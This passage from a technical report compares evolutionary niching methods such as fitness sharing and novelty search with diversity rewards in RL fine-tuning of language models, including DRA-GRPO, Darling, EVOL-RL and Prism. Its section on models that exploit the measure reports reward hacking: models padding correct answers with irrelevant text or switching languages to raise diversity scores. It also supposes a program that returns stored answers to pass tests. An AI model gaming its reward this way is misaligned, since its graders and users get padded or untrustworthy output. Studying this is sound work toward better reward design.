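where r is half the longest diagonal of the space. A sphere of radius r encloses the whole space, and the formula splits its volume equally among q smaller spheres, one around each peak. Five peaks on the line from 0 to 1 give r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, which is the radius Sareni and Krähenbühl used on their five-peak landscapes.

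Shir and Bäck (2006) explain in *Niche Radius Adaptation in the CMA-ES Niching Algorithm* that the formula assumes the user knows or can estimate the number of peaks, and that every peak lies at least 2σ from the others. This information is seldom available for real problems. Using a single radius for all candidates also assumes that the peaks are roughly evenly spaced. Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of radius the "major flaw" of fitness sharing.

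Some landscapes may have no good niche radius. In *Comparing lbest PSO Niching algorithms Using Different Position Update Rules*, Li and Deb describe a landscape with nine pairs of equally high peaks, where the peaks in each pair are very close and the pairs are far apart. A radius small enough to separate the peaks in a pair creates many tiny niches, each with too few candidates to search well. A larger radius merges each pair into one niche.

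Small errors can be costly too. Della Cioppa, Marcelli and Napoli (2011), in *Speciation in Evolutionary Algorithms*, warn that slight changes to the parameters can make an algorithm lose even the best solutions. The coexistence condition for overlapping niches shows when to expect trouble. Suppose two peaks lie a distance D apart, the lower has a fraction f of the other's height, and the sharing function is triangular. In a large population the lower peak survives only if

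σ < D / (1 − f)

A peak 90% as high as its neighbour can persist with a radius of up to ten times the distance between them. For a peak 50% as high, the limit is twice the distance, and for one 10% as high, it is 1.11 times (all three limits are derived here).

When answers are rewarded only as right or wrong, all correct modes earn the same reward, so two of them can coexist at any radius, but a wide radius weakens the pressure that keeps them balanced. At a radius of 10D, the difference between their niche counts is a tenth of what it would be without overlap.

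The 1989 formula is little help with text embeddings, which are lists of hundreds of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For five peaks in a space whose sides all have length 1, the formula's radius exceeds the typical distance between two random points once the space has eight or more dimensions. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly every pair of points would count as similar (calculated here).

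### One group at four radii

Suppose a group contains eight correct solutions to a quadratic equation. Five use the quadratic formula in nearly identical words and lie 0.1 from one another. A sixth is a reformatted copy of these, at a distance of 0.3 from each. The last two solve the equation by factoring. They lie 0.1 apart and 0.6 from all the others. The triangular sharing function gives these niche counts:

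| Radius | Each common solution | Reformatted copy | Each factoring solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 1.2 | 6.42 | 5.75 | 4.92 |

At a radius of 0.05 no two solutions count as similar, so sharing has no effect. At 0.2 the reformatted copy has the smallest count and keeps its full reward of 1, while each factoring solution gets 0.67 and each common one 0.33. Training would then reward the model most for changing a solution's layout. The factoring solutions get more reward than the reformatted copy only when the radius exceeds 0.35. At 1.2 the solutions are in the right order, but the largest count is only about 30% above the smallest.

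The contrast between factoring and the common solutions is greatest at a radius of 0.6, where the counts are 1.83 and 4.83. A person sorting the solutions by strategy would count 2 and 6.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can hide the weakness of a wide radius. When all eight solutions are correct, the advantage of a factoring solution exceeds that of a common one by 2.36 at a radius of 1.2 and by 2.29 at a radius of 0.4. If the group also contains one wrong answer unlike any of the others, the gap falls to 0.84 at the wide radius and 1.91 at the narrow one. A wide radius therefore works about as well as a narrow one on prompts the model has mastered, but much less well on the rest.

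A policy also trains on many prompts, and the distances between outputs differ from prompt to prompt. If all the distances were twice as large on another prompt, a radius of 0.4 would act like 0.2 does here, and the reformatted copy would win again. Using one radius for all prompts therefore assumes more than using one radius for a single landscape.

### Radii that adapt, and striation

Some niching methods are designed to learn the radius. In *On the Role of Population Size and Niche Radius in Fitness Sharing*, Della Cioppa and Marcelli (2004) estimate the best radius and population size without prior knowledge of the landscape. Their method still gives every niche the same radius, as Della Cioppa and colleagues later noted.

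Clustering lets niches differ in shape and spacing. Yin and Germay's 1993 method sorts candidates into clusters and applies sharing within each. It merges two clusters whose centres are closer than a minimum distance and starts a new cluster for any candidate farther than a maximum distance from every centre. The user still has to supply both distances.

Dynamic Niche Clustering gives each niche its own radius. Gan and Warwick presented an improved version in *A Variable Radius Niching Technique for Speciation in Genetic Algorithms* at GECCO in 2000. The algorithm starts with one niche around every candidate, moves each niche's centre towards the fittest members, and merges two niches when the centre of one lies within half the other's radius. In tests, it was almost as stable and accurate as ordinary fitness sharing, and it needed far fewer comparisons once the number of niches had settled.

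The original version had an unexpected fault when two niches climbed the same peak from opposite sides and began to overlap near the top. Candidates in the overlap belonged to both niches, so the algorithm divided their fitness by both niche counts in turn. Their scores fell so low that selection removed them, leaving two stable subpopulations on the slopes and few candidates at the summit. Gan and Warwick named this effect striation, after the stripes it produced in plots of the population.

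For example, suppose two niches of ten candidates overlap at a summit of height 1, and each niche count is 10 for simplicity. A candidate on the slope has fitness 0.8 and belongs to only one niche, so its shared fitness is 0.08. Dividing the summit candidate's fitness by both counts gives 0.01, and dividing it by their sum gives 0.05, so the slope candidate has the higher shared fitness either way. Gan and Warwick divide by the larger count only, which gives the summit candidate 0.10 and lets the two niches merge.

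Shir and Bäck adapt the radius for each candidate. They tie it to the candidate's step size (the typical distance of its mutations) and set a target number of members per niche. They then divide each candidate's fitness by a penalty for missing the target. With a target of ten, the penalty is 1.4 for a niche of eight and 5 for a niche of twelve, so selection favours radii that capture about ten candidates. The method found unevenly spaced peaks that methods with a fixed radius could not handle, but on some problems the speed of adaptation needed tuning.

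Della Cioppa and colleagues' Adaptive Species Discovery method needs no radius. It measures fitness at several points on the line between two candidates. If fitness at any of these points is lower than at both candidates, a valley separates them and they belong to different niches. Each test requires extra fitness evaluations, and with too few points it can miss a narrow valley. The test has no obvious equivalent for text, because there is no solution halfway between factoring and using the quadratic formula for a program to score.

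### Measuring the distance between texts

Developers have used five main kinds of measure to compare rollouts. These measures differ most in how they treat two texts that express the same idea in different words.

| Measure | What it compares | A reworded copy counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token overlap | Shared sequences of words or word pieces | Different |
| Embedding distance | Vectors that represent meaning | Partly different |
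| Learned classifier | A trained model's verdict on each pair | Usually the same, if the training labels treat it so |
| Judge model | The verdict of a prompted language model | Usually the same, if the prompt asks for it |
| Executable check | The result a program extracts from the output | The same |

The first two give graded distances, so a developer has to choose a radius or another way to turn distance into a bonus. The other three give a yes-or-no answer, and the training labels, the wording of a prompt or the code of a program determines where the boundary falls.

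### Embeddings without a cutoff

DRA-GRPO is fitness sharing with embeddings. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, use a small pretrained model to embed each rollout and replace its reward with

reward / (1 + the sum of its cosine similarities to the other rollouts).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Chen and colleagues derive the divisor from a measure of shared information between sets. If distance is defined as 1 minus cosine similarity and no similarity is negative, the divisor also equals the niche count for a triangular sharing function with a radius of 1 (derived here).

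In the example with eight solutions, a wide radius of 1 gives niche counts of 6.1 for each common solution, 5.3 for the reformatted copy and 4.3 for each factoring solution. A factoring solution therefore scores about 40% more than a common one, whereas it would score three times as much if the solutions were sorted by strategy. The difference would be even smaller with embeddings that place all answers to a question close together.

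Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,000 mathematics problems, with six rollouts per prompt. The run cost about $55, and computing the embeddings made each step about 6% slower. They reported the percentage of problems the model solved with one answer per problem.

| Benchmark | GRPO | DRA with GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DRA with Dr. GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME24 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
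| MATH-500 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| AMC23 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| Minerva | 32.4 | 32.4 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.0 | 53.0 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| Average | 54.8 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 58.2 |

The average gain of 1.9 points over GRPO overstates the improvement, because it comes from four more solved problems across all five benchmarks. AIME24 has only 30 problems and AMC23 only 40, so a few more correct answers can raise the average noticeably. The gain over Dr. GRPO is broader and includes nine more problems on MATH-500. Both comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the model used more strategies.

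Chen and colleagues also checked whether solutions further apart in the embedding space have more different rewards, and found no statistically significant correlation for over 80% of prompts. This supports their claim that the reward carries little information about variety, but it doesn't establish that embedding distance measures differences in strategy, which they list as an assumption of the method.

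### Nearest neighbours and unclustered outputs

A bonus that uses only the closest neighbour doesn't need a radius. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards each response whose quality is above a threshold for its embedding distance to the nearest other response in the group. In the example with eight solutions, that distance is 0.3 for the reformatted copy and 0.1 for all the others, including the factoring solutions. A single factoring solution would score 0.6, but a second one removes most of the bonus for both. A nearest-neighbour bonus therefore favours modes that appear exactly once in a group, and it can't distinguish a mode with two members from a mode with five (derived here).

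Density-based clustering doesn't require a fixed radius either, but it leaves some outputs without a cluster. *R²PO* (2026) uses one such algorithm, HDBSCAN, to measure the diversity of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems. After GRPO training, the 64 rollouts sampled for each prompt formed 2.5 clusters on average, and about 26 of them belonged to no cluster.

The paper uses these clusters for evaluation only. A rarity bonus based on them would depend heavily on how the unclustered rollouts were treated. Counting each as its own mode would give about 40% of the rollouts the largest possible bonus, while counting them all as one mode would make outputs with nothing in common share a reward.

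### Darling's learned classifier

Darling, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, relies on a classifier that compares responses two at a time. The reward of a response is

quality × the share of the other responses that are not equivalent to it,

with the second factor scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a group of eight with one mode of five responses and another of three, a response in the larger mode has its quality multiplied by 3/7 and one in the smaller mode by 5/7.

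With only two modes, this rule leads to the same balance as fitness sharing, with each mode's probability proportional to its quality. With more modes, it protects new modes less than fitness sharing does. If m equally good modes divide the policy evenly, each response keeps a fraction 1 − 1/m of its quality, so a new mode can grow only if its quality exceeds that fraction of the established modes' quality. The threshold is 50% for two established modes and 90% for ten, whereas exact fitness sharing lets any mode with a positive reward grow (derived here for large groups).

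The multiplication can also erase the quality signal. If the classifier labels all eight responses equivalent, every diversity score is zero, and right and wrong answers receive the same reward unless the scaling prevents it. Something like striation can happen too. A solution that combines two strategies receives no reward, however good it is, if the classifier labels it equivalent to every other solution in the group.

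For everyday prompts, the team trained the classifier on 1,000 pairs of responses that people had labelled. On 100 further pairs, it agreed with the human labels 78% of the time. For mathematics, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the labels, and a second classifier matched them on 89% of 200 test pairs. The 89% measures agreement with another model, so it isn't comparable with the 78%.

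Classifier errors have much the same effect as a wide radius. Suppose seven of eight responses are equivalent and one is different. A perfect classifier gives the different response seven times the diversity score of each of the others. The ratio falls to 4.0 if 11% of the verdicts are wrong at random, and to 2.6 if 22% are wrong (calculated here).

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 everyday prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and a reward model to score quality. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers, adjusted for length. It also shows the average number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts with many good answers.

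| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Darling with the standard deviation | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Darling normally leaves out the standard deviation, so the fairest comparison is with the third row. Against that row, the gain in win rate drops from 6.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but the gain in distinct answers remains large. Adding the diversity score to quality instead of multiplying the two worked almost as well, with a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, Darling gave 4.26 distinct answers, compared with 2.31 under GRPO.

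The count of distinct answers isn't fully independent evidence, because NoveltyBench's classifier, though separate from the one in Darling's reward, was trained on the same human labels. If both classifiers make the same errors, training could exploit those errors and the benchmark would count the result as diversity. Darling also did better on a creative writing test with a different judge, most clearly in originality and avoiding clichés, but that test scores the quality of each text separately.

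The team compared Darling with GRPO on four competition mathematics benchmarks. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using Darling instead of GRPO raised average pass@1 from 23.4% to 26.9% and average pass@128 from 53.4% to 61.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it raised average pass@128 from 60.0% to 70.2%. The paper's summary reports a 1.9-point gain in pass@1 for the larger model, but the paper's full results average to a 3.9-point gain.

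### What a judge is asked to compare

Uniqueness-Aware RL groups solutions by strategy using a judge model, which needs no training examples. But judges aren't necessarily more accurate than small classifiers. Darling tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and its trained classifier on the same 100 human-labelled pairs, and both judges agreed with people less often than the classifier did. Those labels concern everyday prompts, so the result may not apply to mathematical strategies.

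The prompt determines how fine the distinctions are, much as the radius does in fitness sharing. The judge in Uniqueness-Aware RL ignores differences of detail within a strategy, but the prompt that produced Darling's mathematics labels asks for the verdict "different" even when two solutions share a general approach, as long as they differ in crucial steps. The same eight rollouts could therefore form two clusters under one prompt and four under the other, which would change each rollout's bonus.

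### Models that exploit the measure

Random errors in judging whether outputs are the same weaken a diversity bonus, but systematic errors can change what a model learns. If adding irrelevant text reliably makes an answer look different, training will reinforce adding it.

The Darling team observed this when they replaced the classifier with a measure of token overlap, which scored each response by the share of its four-token sequences that appeared in no other response in the group. On mathematics problems, the model learned to switch languages or to continue after the final answer with remarks about the problem's difficulty and what it had learned. If 20% of the sequences in a 300-token solution are unique, adding 300 tokens of unrelated text raises the share to about 60% and triples the reward.

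Single-answer accuracy fell to 22.5%, below ordinary GRPO's 23.4%. On everyday prompts, the token measure matched Darling in quality but produced only 3.59 distinct answers, compared with Darling's 5.49, evidently because different wording was easier to produce than different content.

Models can exploit embedding-based diversity scores in the same way. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained on school mathematics first gave the correct answer, which secured the accuracy reward, and then added random text to increase its diversity score. When the researchers multiplied the diversity score by the similarity between the prompt and the response, the model added text superficially related to the question. The problem disappeared when they used a reward model, which scores the entire response rather than only the final answer.

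A learned classifier makes the trick harder but may not prevent it. In one example from Darling, the user asks for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and tells the model not to explain its reasoning. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it named Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, each time with several sentences of reasons. The paper counts the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because their reasons differ, even though the user had told the model not to give any. A handful of examples can't show that the diversity reward caused the longer answers, and the reward model may also have scored them higher.

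Developers have tried several defences. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the diversity reward, which limits how much a model can gain by exploiting the measure, and gives it only to correct answers. That restriction stops a model from sacrificing accuracy for novelty, but it wouldn't have stopped the irrelevant additions described above, because those answers were correct. *Forty Shades of Blue* directly penalises excessive length, replies in the wrong language and stray formatting, though such penalties only block exploits that someone has already thought of. It also removes a model's hidden reasoning before computing embeddings, so variation there isn't rewarded.

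Executable checks make it much harder for a model to pass off superficial changes as diversity. ModeBench's mode identifiers, for example, ignore wording altogether. For code, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* cites earlier work that treats two programs as equivalent if they return the same output for every test input. Under this rule, adding comments or renaming variables doesn't make a program count as new. But two different sorting algorithms also count as the same, because they return the same sorted list, so the rule can't reward a model for finding a new algorithm.

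## Deceptive niches and rare outputs that are bad

Even a perfect measure of similarity gives no information about quality. A rare output may be the start of a better strategy or a mistake, and a rarity bonus rewards both. Niching methods have the same difficulty on deceptive problems, where nearby rewards lead the search away from the best solutions.

### What makes a problem deceptive

David Goldberg defined deception in 1987 in terms of building blocks, the short pieces of a solution that crossover combines. On a deceptive problem, the pieces that score best on average don't belong to the best solutions.

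*Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) constructs deceptive problems from short bit strings whose score depends only on the number of ones. In one six-bit example, strings with three ones score 0.7, those with two or four score 0.35, and those with one or five score 0. The two best strings, 000000 and 111111, score 1. Each of the 20 strings with three ones is a local peak, because changing any bit halves its score. A candidate that changes one bit at a time has to pass through scores of 0.35 and 0 to get from 000111 to 000000.

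The averages are misleading too. Strings that begin with 01 score 0.44 on average, compared with 0.39 for strings that begin with 00 (calculated here). Selection therefore favours 01, although neither of the best strings begins that way.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use "deceptive" more broadly, for any problem on which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach its goal in a reasonable time. They compare such problems to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart doesn't work and you have to push them together first to get out. They also warn that fitness sharing and similar methods can still fail if local peaks are everywhere, or if differences between genomes don't match differences in behaviour.

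### Thirty-two good peaks among five million

Goldberg, Deb and Horn joined five six-bit blocks of this kind into a 30-bit test function. A string's fitness is the sum of its five block scores. Each block has 2 best strings and 20 deceptive ones, so the function has 22⁵ = 5,153,632 peaks, of which only 2⁵ = 32 reach the maximum of 5. The other peaks range from 3.203, when all five blocks are deceptive, to 4.641, when only one is.

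A random string has about a 1 in 34 million chance of being one of the 32 best. But in a random population of 100, about three candidates have a best string in any given block (calculated here), so an algorithm can succeed if it keeps those candidates long enough for crossover to combine their blocks.

Sareni and Krähenbühl ran each niching method 100 times on this function, with 100 candidates and 200 generations. Fitness sharing without scaling kept none of the 32 best peaks. Clearing, which leaves full fitness only to the best few candidates in each niche, kept between 14 and 15 on average. No method kept all 32. The test was demanding because there were only about three candidates per peak. Goldberg had solved the problem with fitness sharing, but he used 5,000 candidates and raised fitness to the 15th power.

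Unscaled sharing fails because of how its formula reduces fitness. Sareni and Krähenbühl set the niche radius to a fifth of the largest possible distance, or six bits. Two random strings differ in about 15 bits, so an ordinary candidate early in the search has few neighbours inside its radius and keeps nearly all its fitness. If a perfect solution has one exact copy, each has a shared fitness of 5/2 = 2.5, which is lower than the fitness of a lone candidate on even the worst local peak (3.203). Selection then favours the worse candidate (derived here).

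Changing the radius doesn't solve the problem. Deb and colleagues point out that a small radius creates too many niches to fill, and a large one merges several of the best solutions.

### The scaling dilemma

Raising fitness to a power before sharing makes the best peaks stand out more. On this function, a best peak is only 1.08 times as high as the highest local peaks, but at the 15th power the ratio is about 3.1.

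The same power also magnifies early differences between candidates that are all far from a solution. A candidate with two blocks solved and three at the deceptive optimum has a fitness of 3.92, and at the 15th power it counts for 21 times as much as a candidate with none solved. Its copies keep an advantage over an isolated candidate with none solved until about 21 copies share the niche, so five such clusters could fill a population of 100. Candidates holding the solutions to other blocks may then be lost (all derived here).

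Darwen and Yao (1995), in *A dilemma for fitness sharing with a scaling function*, describe this conflict. Sharing often needs scaling to work, but scaling destroys the diversity that sharing is meant to protect. They warn that researchers can easily mistake the resulting failure for deception in the problem. Because of this dilemma, sharing with scaling needs a larger population than the number of peaks alone would require, and researchers often finish a run with simple hill climbing. It also implies that changing the scaling power gradually during a run will help, which Darwen and Yao confirmed by experiment. Sareni and Krähenbühl found the same on the 32-peak function, where sharing did better when the power rose to 15 over the run than when it was 15 throughout.

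In fine-tuning, the dilemma arises with graded rewards but not with right-or-wrong rewards, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any power. Under exact sharing, two modes with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 split the policy's probability 53 to 47, which hardly favours the better one. Raising the scores to the 15th power makes the split 85 to 15, but a mode that scores 0.5 would practically vanish (calculated here).

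### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley deal with deception by not rewarding progress towards the goal. Their algorithm, novelty search, scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from that of its nearest neighbours, both in the current population and in a record of past behaviours. In their maze experiment, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, and some dead ends bring it close to the goal without leading there. An algorithm that rewards closeness keeps selecting robots that end up in these dead ends, whereas novelty search stops rewarding a dead end once a few robots have ended up there.

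Novelty search found robots that solved the maze in significantly fewer evaluations than the search for closeness did. In a second experiment, it produced two-legged walkers that travelled significantly further.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search is feasible. First, many different genomes produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours than genomes. Second, the number of simple behaviours is limited, so a search that keeps finding new ones must eventually move on to more complex ones. They add that novelty search does not solve every problem.

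On the 32-peak function, whether novelty helps the search depends on how behaviour is described. If every distinct string counts as a new behaviour, there are about a billion behaviours, 1 in 34 million is a best solution, and novelty gives the search no guidance. If the description records only the number of ones in each block, there are 7⁵ = 16,807 behaviours, and 1 in 525 is a best solution. Novelty would then push the blocks towards unusual counts, including the 0 and 6 that the best solutions need (derived here).

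Text is much closer to the first description. Nearly all possible strings of a few hundred words are both new and gibberish. A language model trained only for novelty could earn reward indefinitely without writing a useful answer, so fine-tuning methods combine novelty with a measure of quality.

### Mistakes, exploits and shortcuts

Suppose a model is learning to write programs, which are graded by a set of tests. A rare program that fails the tests gets no reward, so the only danger is that a rarity bonus makes up for this. Another rare program might recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. This exploit passes the tests, so every method that relies on them to judge quality treats it as a valuable new mode.

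Deception in the strict sense occurs when a common shortcut keeps training from developing a better strategy. Suppose a model uses a quick method in 90% of attempts and succeeds in 60% of those. It uses a more careful method in 2% of attempts and succeeds in 30% of those, but with practice the careful method would succeed 95% of the time. All other outputs fail. The average reward is 0.546, so the careful method scores below average and ordinary training makes it rarer.

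A rarity bonus helps here. If training divides each reward by the frequency of the method used, the careful method gains probability until it makes up a third of the outputs. Before practice has any effect, this shift lowers the overall success rate from about 55% to 50%. As practice raises the careful method's success rate to 95%, its share rises to 61% (derived here from the softmax model).

The same division works less well when one of the strategies is an exploit. Suppose a policy has four honest strategies and one exploit, and the grader accepts all five. Exact sharing gives each of them 20%. If the exploit had already taken over the policy, sharing would reduce it from nearly 100% to 20%. But if the exploit started at 0.1%, sharing would raise it 200-fold, to 20%, whereas ordinary training would probably have let a common honest strategy crowd it out.

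### Adding and multiplying

Whether a diversity bonus raises the reward for a rare mistake depends on how training combines the bonus with the grader's score. Suppose seven rollouts in a group of eight give the same good answer and the eighth gives a different one. A rollout's diversity is the share of the other rollouts that give a different answer, so it is 1/7 for each common rollout and 1 for the lone one. The table shows the reward for each common rollout, then the reward for the lone one, both calculated for this report.

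| The lone rollout | Grader's scores | Diversity added, weight 0.5 | Diversity added, weight 1.5 | Score × diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, scored right or wrong | 1 and 0 | 1.07 and 0.50 | 1.21 and 1.50 | 0.14 and 0 |
| Poor, with a graded score | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.77 and 0.90 | 0.91 and 1.90 | 0.10 and 0.40 |
| An exploit the grader accepts | 1 and 1 | 1.07 and 1.50 | 1.21 and 2.50 | 0.14 and 1 |

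With right-or-wrong scores, adding a bonus favours the wrong answer only if the bonus's weight exceeds 7/6. With graded scores, a weight of 0.35 is enough. Multiplication protects against a wrong answer only if that answer scores exactly zero. In the second row, the poor answer earns four times as much as each good one. Neither adding nor multiplying protects against the exploit.

Adding a bonus to the reward, as Song and colleagues tested, still gives a signal when every answer in a group is wrong, whereas multiplying the reward does not.

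Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, prove a related limit for an idealised policy. Their objective is expected correctness plus λ times the average distance between two sampled outputs. If λ is below 1/(2D), where D is the largest possible distance, every optimal policy gives only correct answers and uses every correct mode. Below that threshold, moving probability from a wrong answer to a correct one always raises the correctness term by more than it can lower the diversity term. The proof assumes that outputs from different modes are further apart than outputs within the same mode, and that the grader is right.

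Gai and colleagues tested GRPO training on four tasks with an added entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more outputs, whether or not they are correct. They also used 200 problems per task to estimate how many distinct correct solutions each task allows.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
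| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown, three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The bonus helped where a random departure from the usual answer had a fair chance of being another correct answer, and hurt where such a departure was probably a mistake. The losses on the first two tasks are notable because pass@8 rewards variety. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so they can't establish a general rule.

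### Differential smoothing

Gai and colleagues respond by treating correct and wrong rollouts differently. Their method, differential smoothing, changes the advantage A of a rollout with probability p to

A − γₚ log p if it is correct, and A + γₙ log p if it is wrong.

Since log p is negative, less probable answers get larger bonuses when correct and larger penalties when wrong. For Countdown, γₚ is 0.03 and γₙ is 0.01. A correct answer gains 0.9 if its log-probability is −30 and 0.6 if it is −20. Wrong answers with those log-probabilities lose 0.3 and 0.2. Longer answers have lower probabilities, so the formula as published also gives long correct answers larger bonuses than short ones.

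Gai and colleagues state a theorem that, for any entropy bonus, some setting of the part that applies to correct answers is enough by itself to produce a policy at least as accurate and as diverse as the one the bonus produces, and no further from the base model. The printed inequality for diversity is reversed relative to their definition, apparently because of a misprint. The theorem assumes correct rewards for every possible output, so its guarantee does not cover exploits.

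In mathematics experiments covering several models and five benchmarks, differential smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. On Countdown it raised pass@k by about 4% for every k tested. The full method beat versions that changed only the correct rollouts or only the wrong ones.

The effect on diversity is clearer when both methods are compared with the untrained model. With one sample, GRPO scored 9.5 points higher than the untrained model, and differential smoothing scored 12.7 points higher. With 8,192 samples, GRPO scored 3.8 points lower than the untrained model, while differential smoothing still scored 1.6 points higher. GRPO had therefore made some problems practically unsolvable, even though the untrained model could solve them with enough samples.

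Differential smoothing's treatment of wrong answers may do harm on deceptive problems. In the earlier example, the careful method appears in about 15% of groups of eight but succeeds in fewer than 5% of them. It usually fails when it appears, and differential smoothing penalises a rare failure more heavily than a common one. Differential smoothing can protect a rare strategy that already succeeds fairly often, but it discourages one that needs practice first (derived here). Gai and colleagues didn't test for this.

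### EVOL-RL and the wrong majority

Some training has no separate grader. TTRL, for example, samples several answers to each question, treats the most common final answer as correct and reinforces it. This vote is a faulty grader, because TTRL rewards a wrong answer whenever it is the most common one.

Zhou and colleagues observed an extreme case when they trained Qwen3-4B with TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested it on the same problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. The trained model solved five problems on the first attempt, and 15 further attempts solved no others. TTRL had reinforced the model's common answers, and the model had lost correct answers it used to find.

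EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but adds a reward for novelty within strict limits. An answer that agrees with the majority receives a reward between 0.5 and 1, and one that disagrees receives between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the reward depends on how much the answer's reasoning differs from that of the other rollouts, measured by text embeddings. An answer without a valid format receives −1. Since the ranges don't overlap, a minority answer can never score higher than a majority one, however novel it is.

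Novelty reduces the penalty for disagreeing with the majority. In a group of five majority and three minority answers, with novelty spread evenly within each set, the most novel minority answer is penalised about 42% less than the least novel one, by this report's calculation. The reduction applies whether the unusual answer is correct or nonsense.

EVOL-RL also includes an entropy bonus and a looser upper limit on how much one update can raise an answer's probability. It beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points on pass@1 and 11.8 on pass@16 across six combinations of model and training set, each tested on five benchmarks. The following results are for Qwen3-4B trained on AIME 2024, with pass@1 listed before pass@16.

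| Test set | Before training | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (training problems) | 10.0 and 32.4 | 16.7 and 16.7 | 20.6 and 40.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 and 30.0 | 4.6 and 18.5 | 17.1 and 42.0 |

The novelty reward's contribution to this gain depends on the training data. When Zhou and colleagues trained on 500 easier problems, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. When they trained on AIME 2024 itself, removing it lowered pass@16 by only about five points, less than removing either the entropy bonus or the looser limit did.

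Among prompts where the majority answer was wrong, they also measured the share with at least one correct minority answer. Between steps 40 and 105 of training, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. The rise under EVOL-RL is what a niching method should produce on a deceptive problem, where the search keeps a good alternative alive while most of the population sits on the wrong peak. However, the comparison covers one model and one training set, and the prompts with a wrong majority differ between steps and between methods. It also tests EVOL-RL as a whole, so it can't show what novelty alone contributed.

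The correct alternatives sometimes differed in substance. In a separate run, a judge model compared pairs of correct solutions to the same problem. It found different mathematical approaches in 11.1% of pairs before training and 22.2% afterwards, but the samples were small (25 and 51 pairs, respectively).

The same components also help when a reliable grader replaces the vote. Adding them to ordinary GRPO with known answers raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 points on AIME 2025.

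### A solvability gate for invented questions

Some systems also invent their own training questions. In R-Zero, one copy of a model, the questioner, writes mathematics problems and another, the solver, learns from them. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, found that the questioner narrows in the same way a solver does. Mishra sorted questions into 128 clusters by meaning. The untrained model wrote questions in 89 of them, and R-Zero's questioner in only 65. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly all variations on the same polynomial-divisibility problem.

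A plain rarity bonus would be risky here, because the easiest way to write an unusual question is to write one that makes no sense. Mishra's method, Prism, therefore multiplies the bonus by a solvability gate:

reward = gate × (1 + 5 × rarity).

The gate depends on the share of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer. It is 1 at 75% agreement, falls to 0.375 at 50% and 0.625 at 90%, and is zero below 50% or above 90%. Rarity falls from 1 for a cluster the questioner has never visited to 0.37 for one it has visited an average number of times.

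A question scores zero if the gate is closed, however rare it is. Within the permitted range, though, rarity can outweigh difficulty. A question at 50% agreement in an unvisited cluster scores 0.375 × 6 = 2.25, while one at the ideal 75% in a heavily overused cluster scores little more than 1 (calculated here).

Prism's questioner covered 107 of the 128 clusters. Its solver outscored R-Zero's, with 16.8% versus 13.4% on AIME 2024 and 81.0% versus 79.6% on the benchmark MATH-500. Prism also starts each new questioner from the latest solver. With the diversity reward alone, the solver scored 80.5% on MATH-500.

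Mishra tested several weights for the rarity term on MATH-500. A weight of 5 scored best, and a weight of 8 scored 78.8%, below R-Zero. Mishra suggests that the questioner began to target obscure clusters instead of generating good questions. That would be the reverse of the scaling dilemma, with too much sharing instead of too much selection. The evidence is thin, because a weight of 1 also scored lower (78.3%) than no rarity term (79.1%), and the sampling error on 500 problems is about 1.8 points.

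The gate measures agreement, which doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If a badly worded question leads the solver to the same mistake in three attempts out of four, the question gets the highest score and the solver trains on the mistake. Rare topics are a likely place for this, since the solver has had little practice on them, so the rarity bonus may direct training towards questions on which the vote is least reliable (derived here). Mishra reports no check of the voted answers against true ones.

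## Clearing, crowding and their counterparts in fine-tuning

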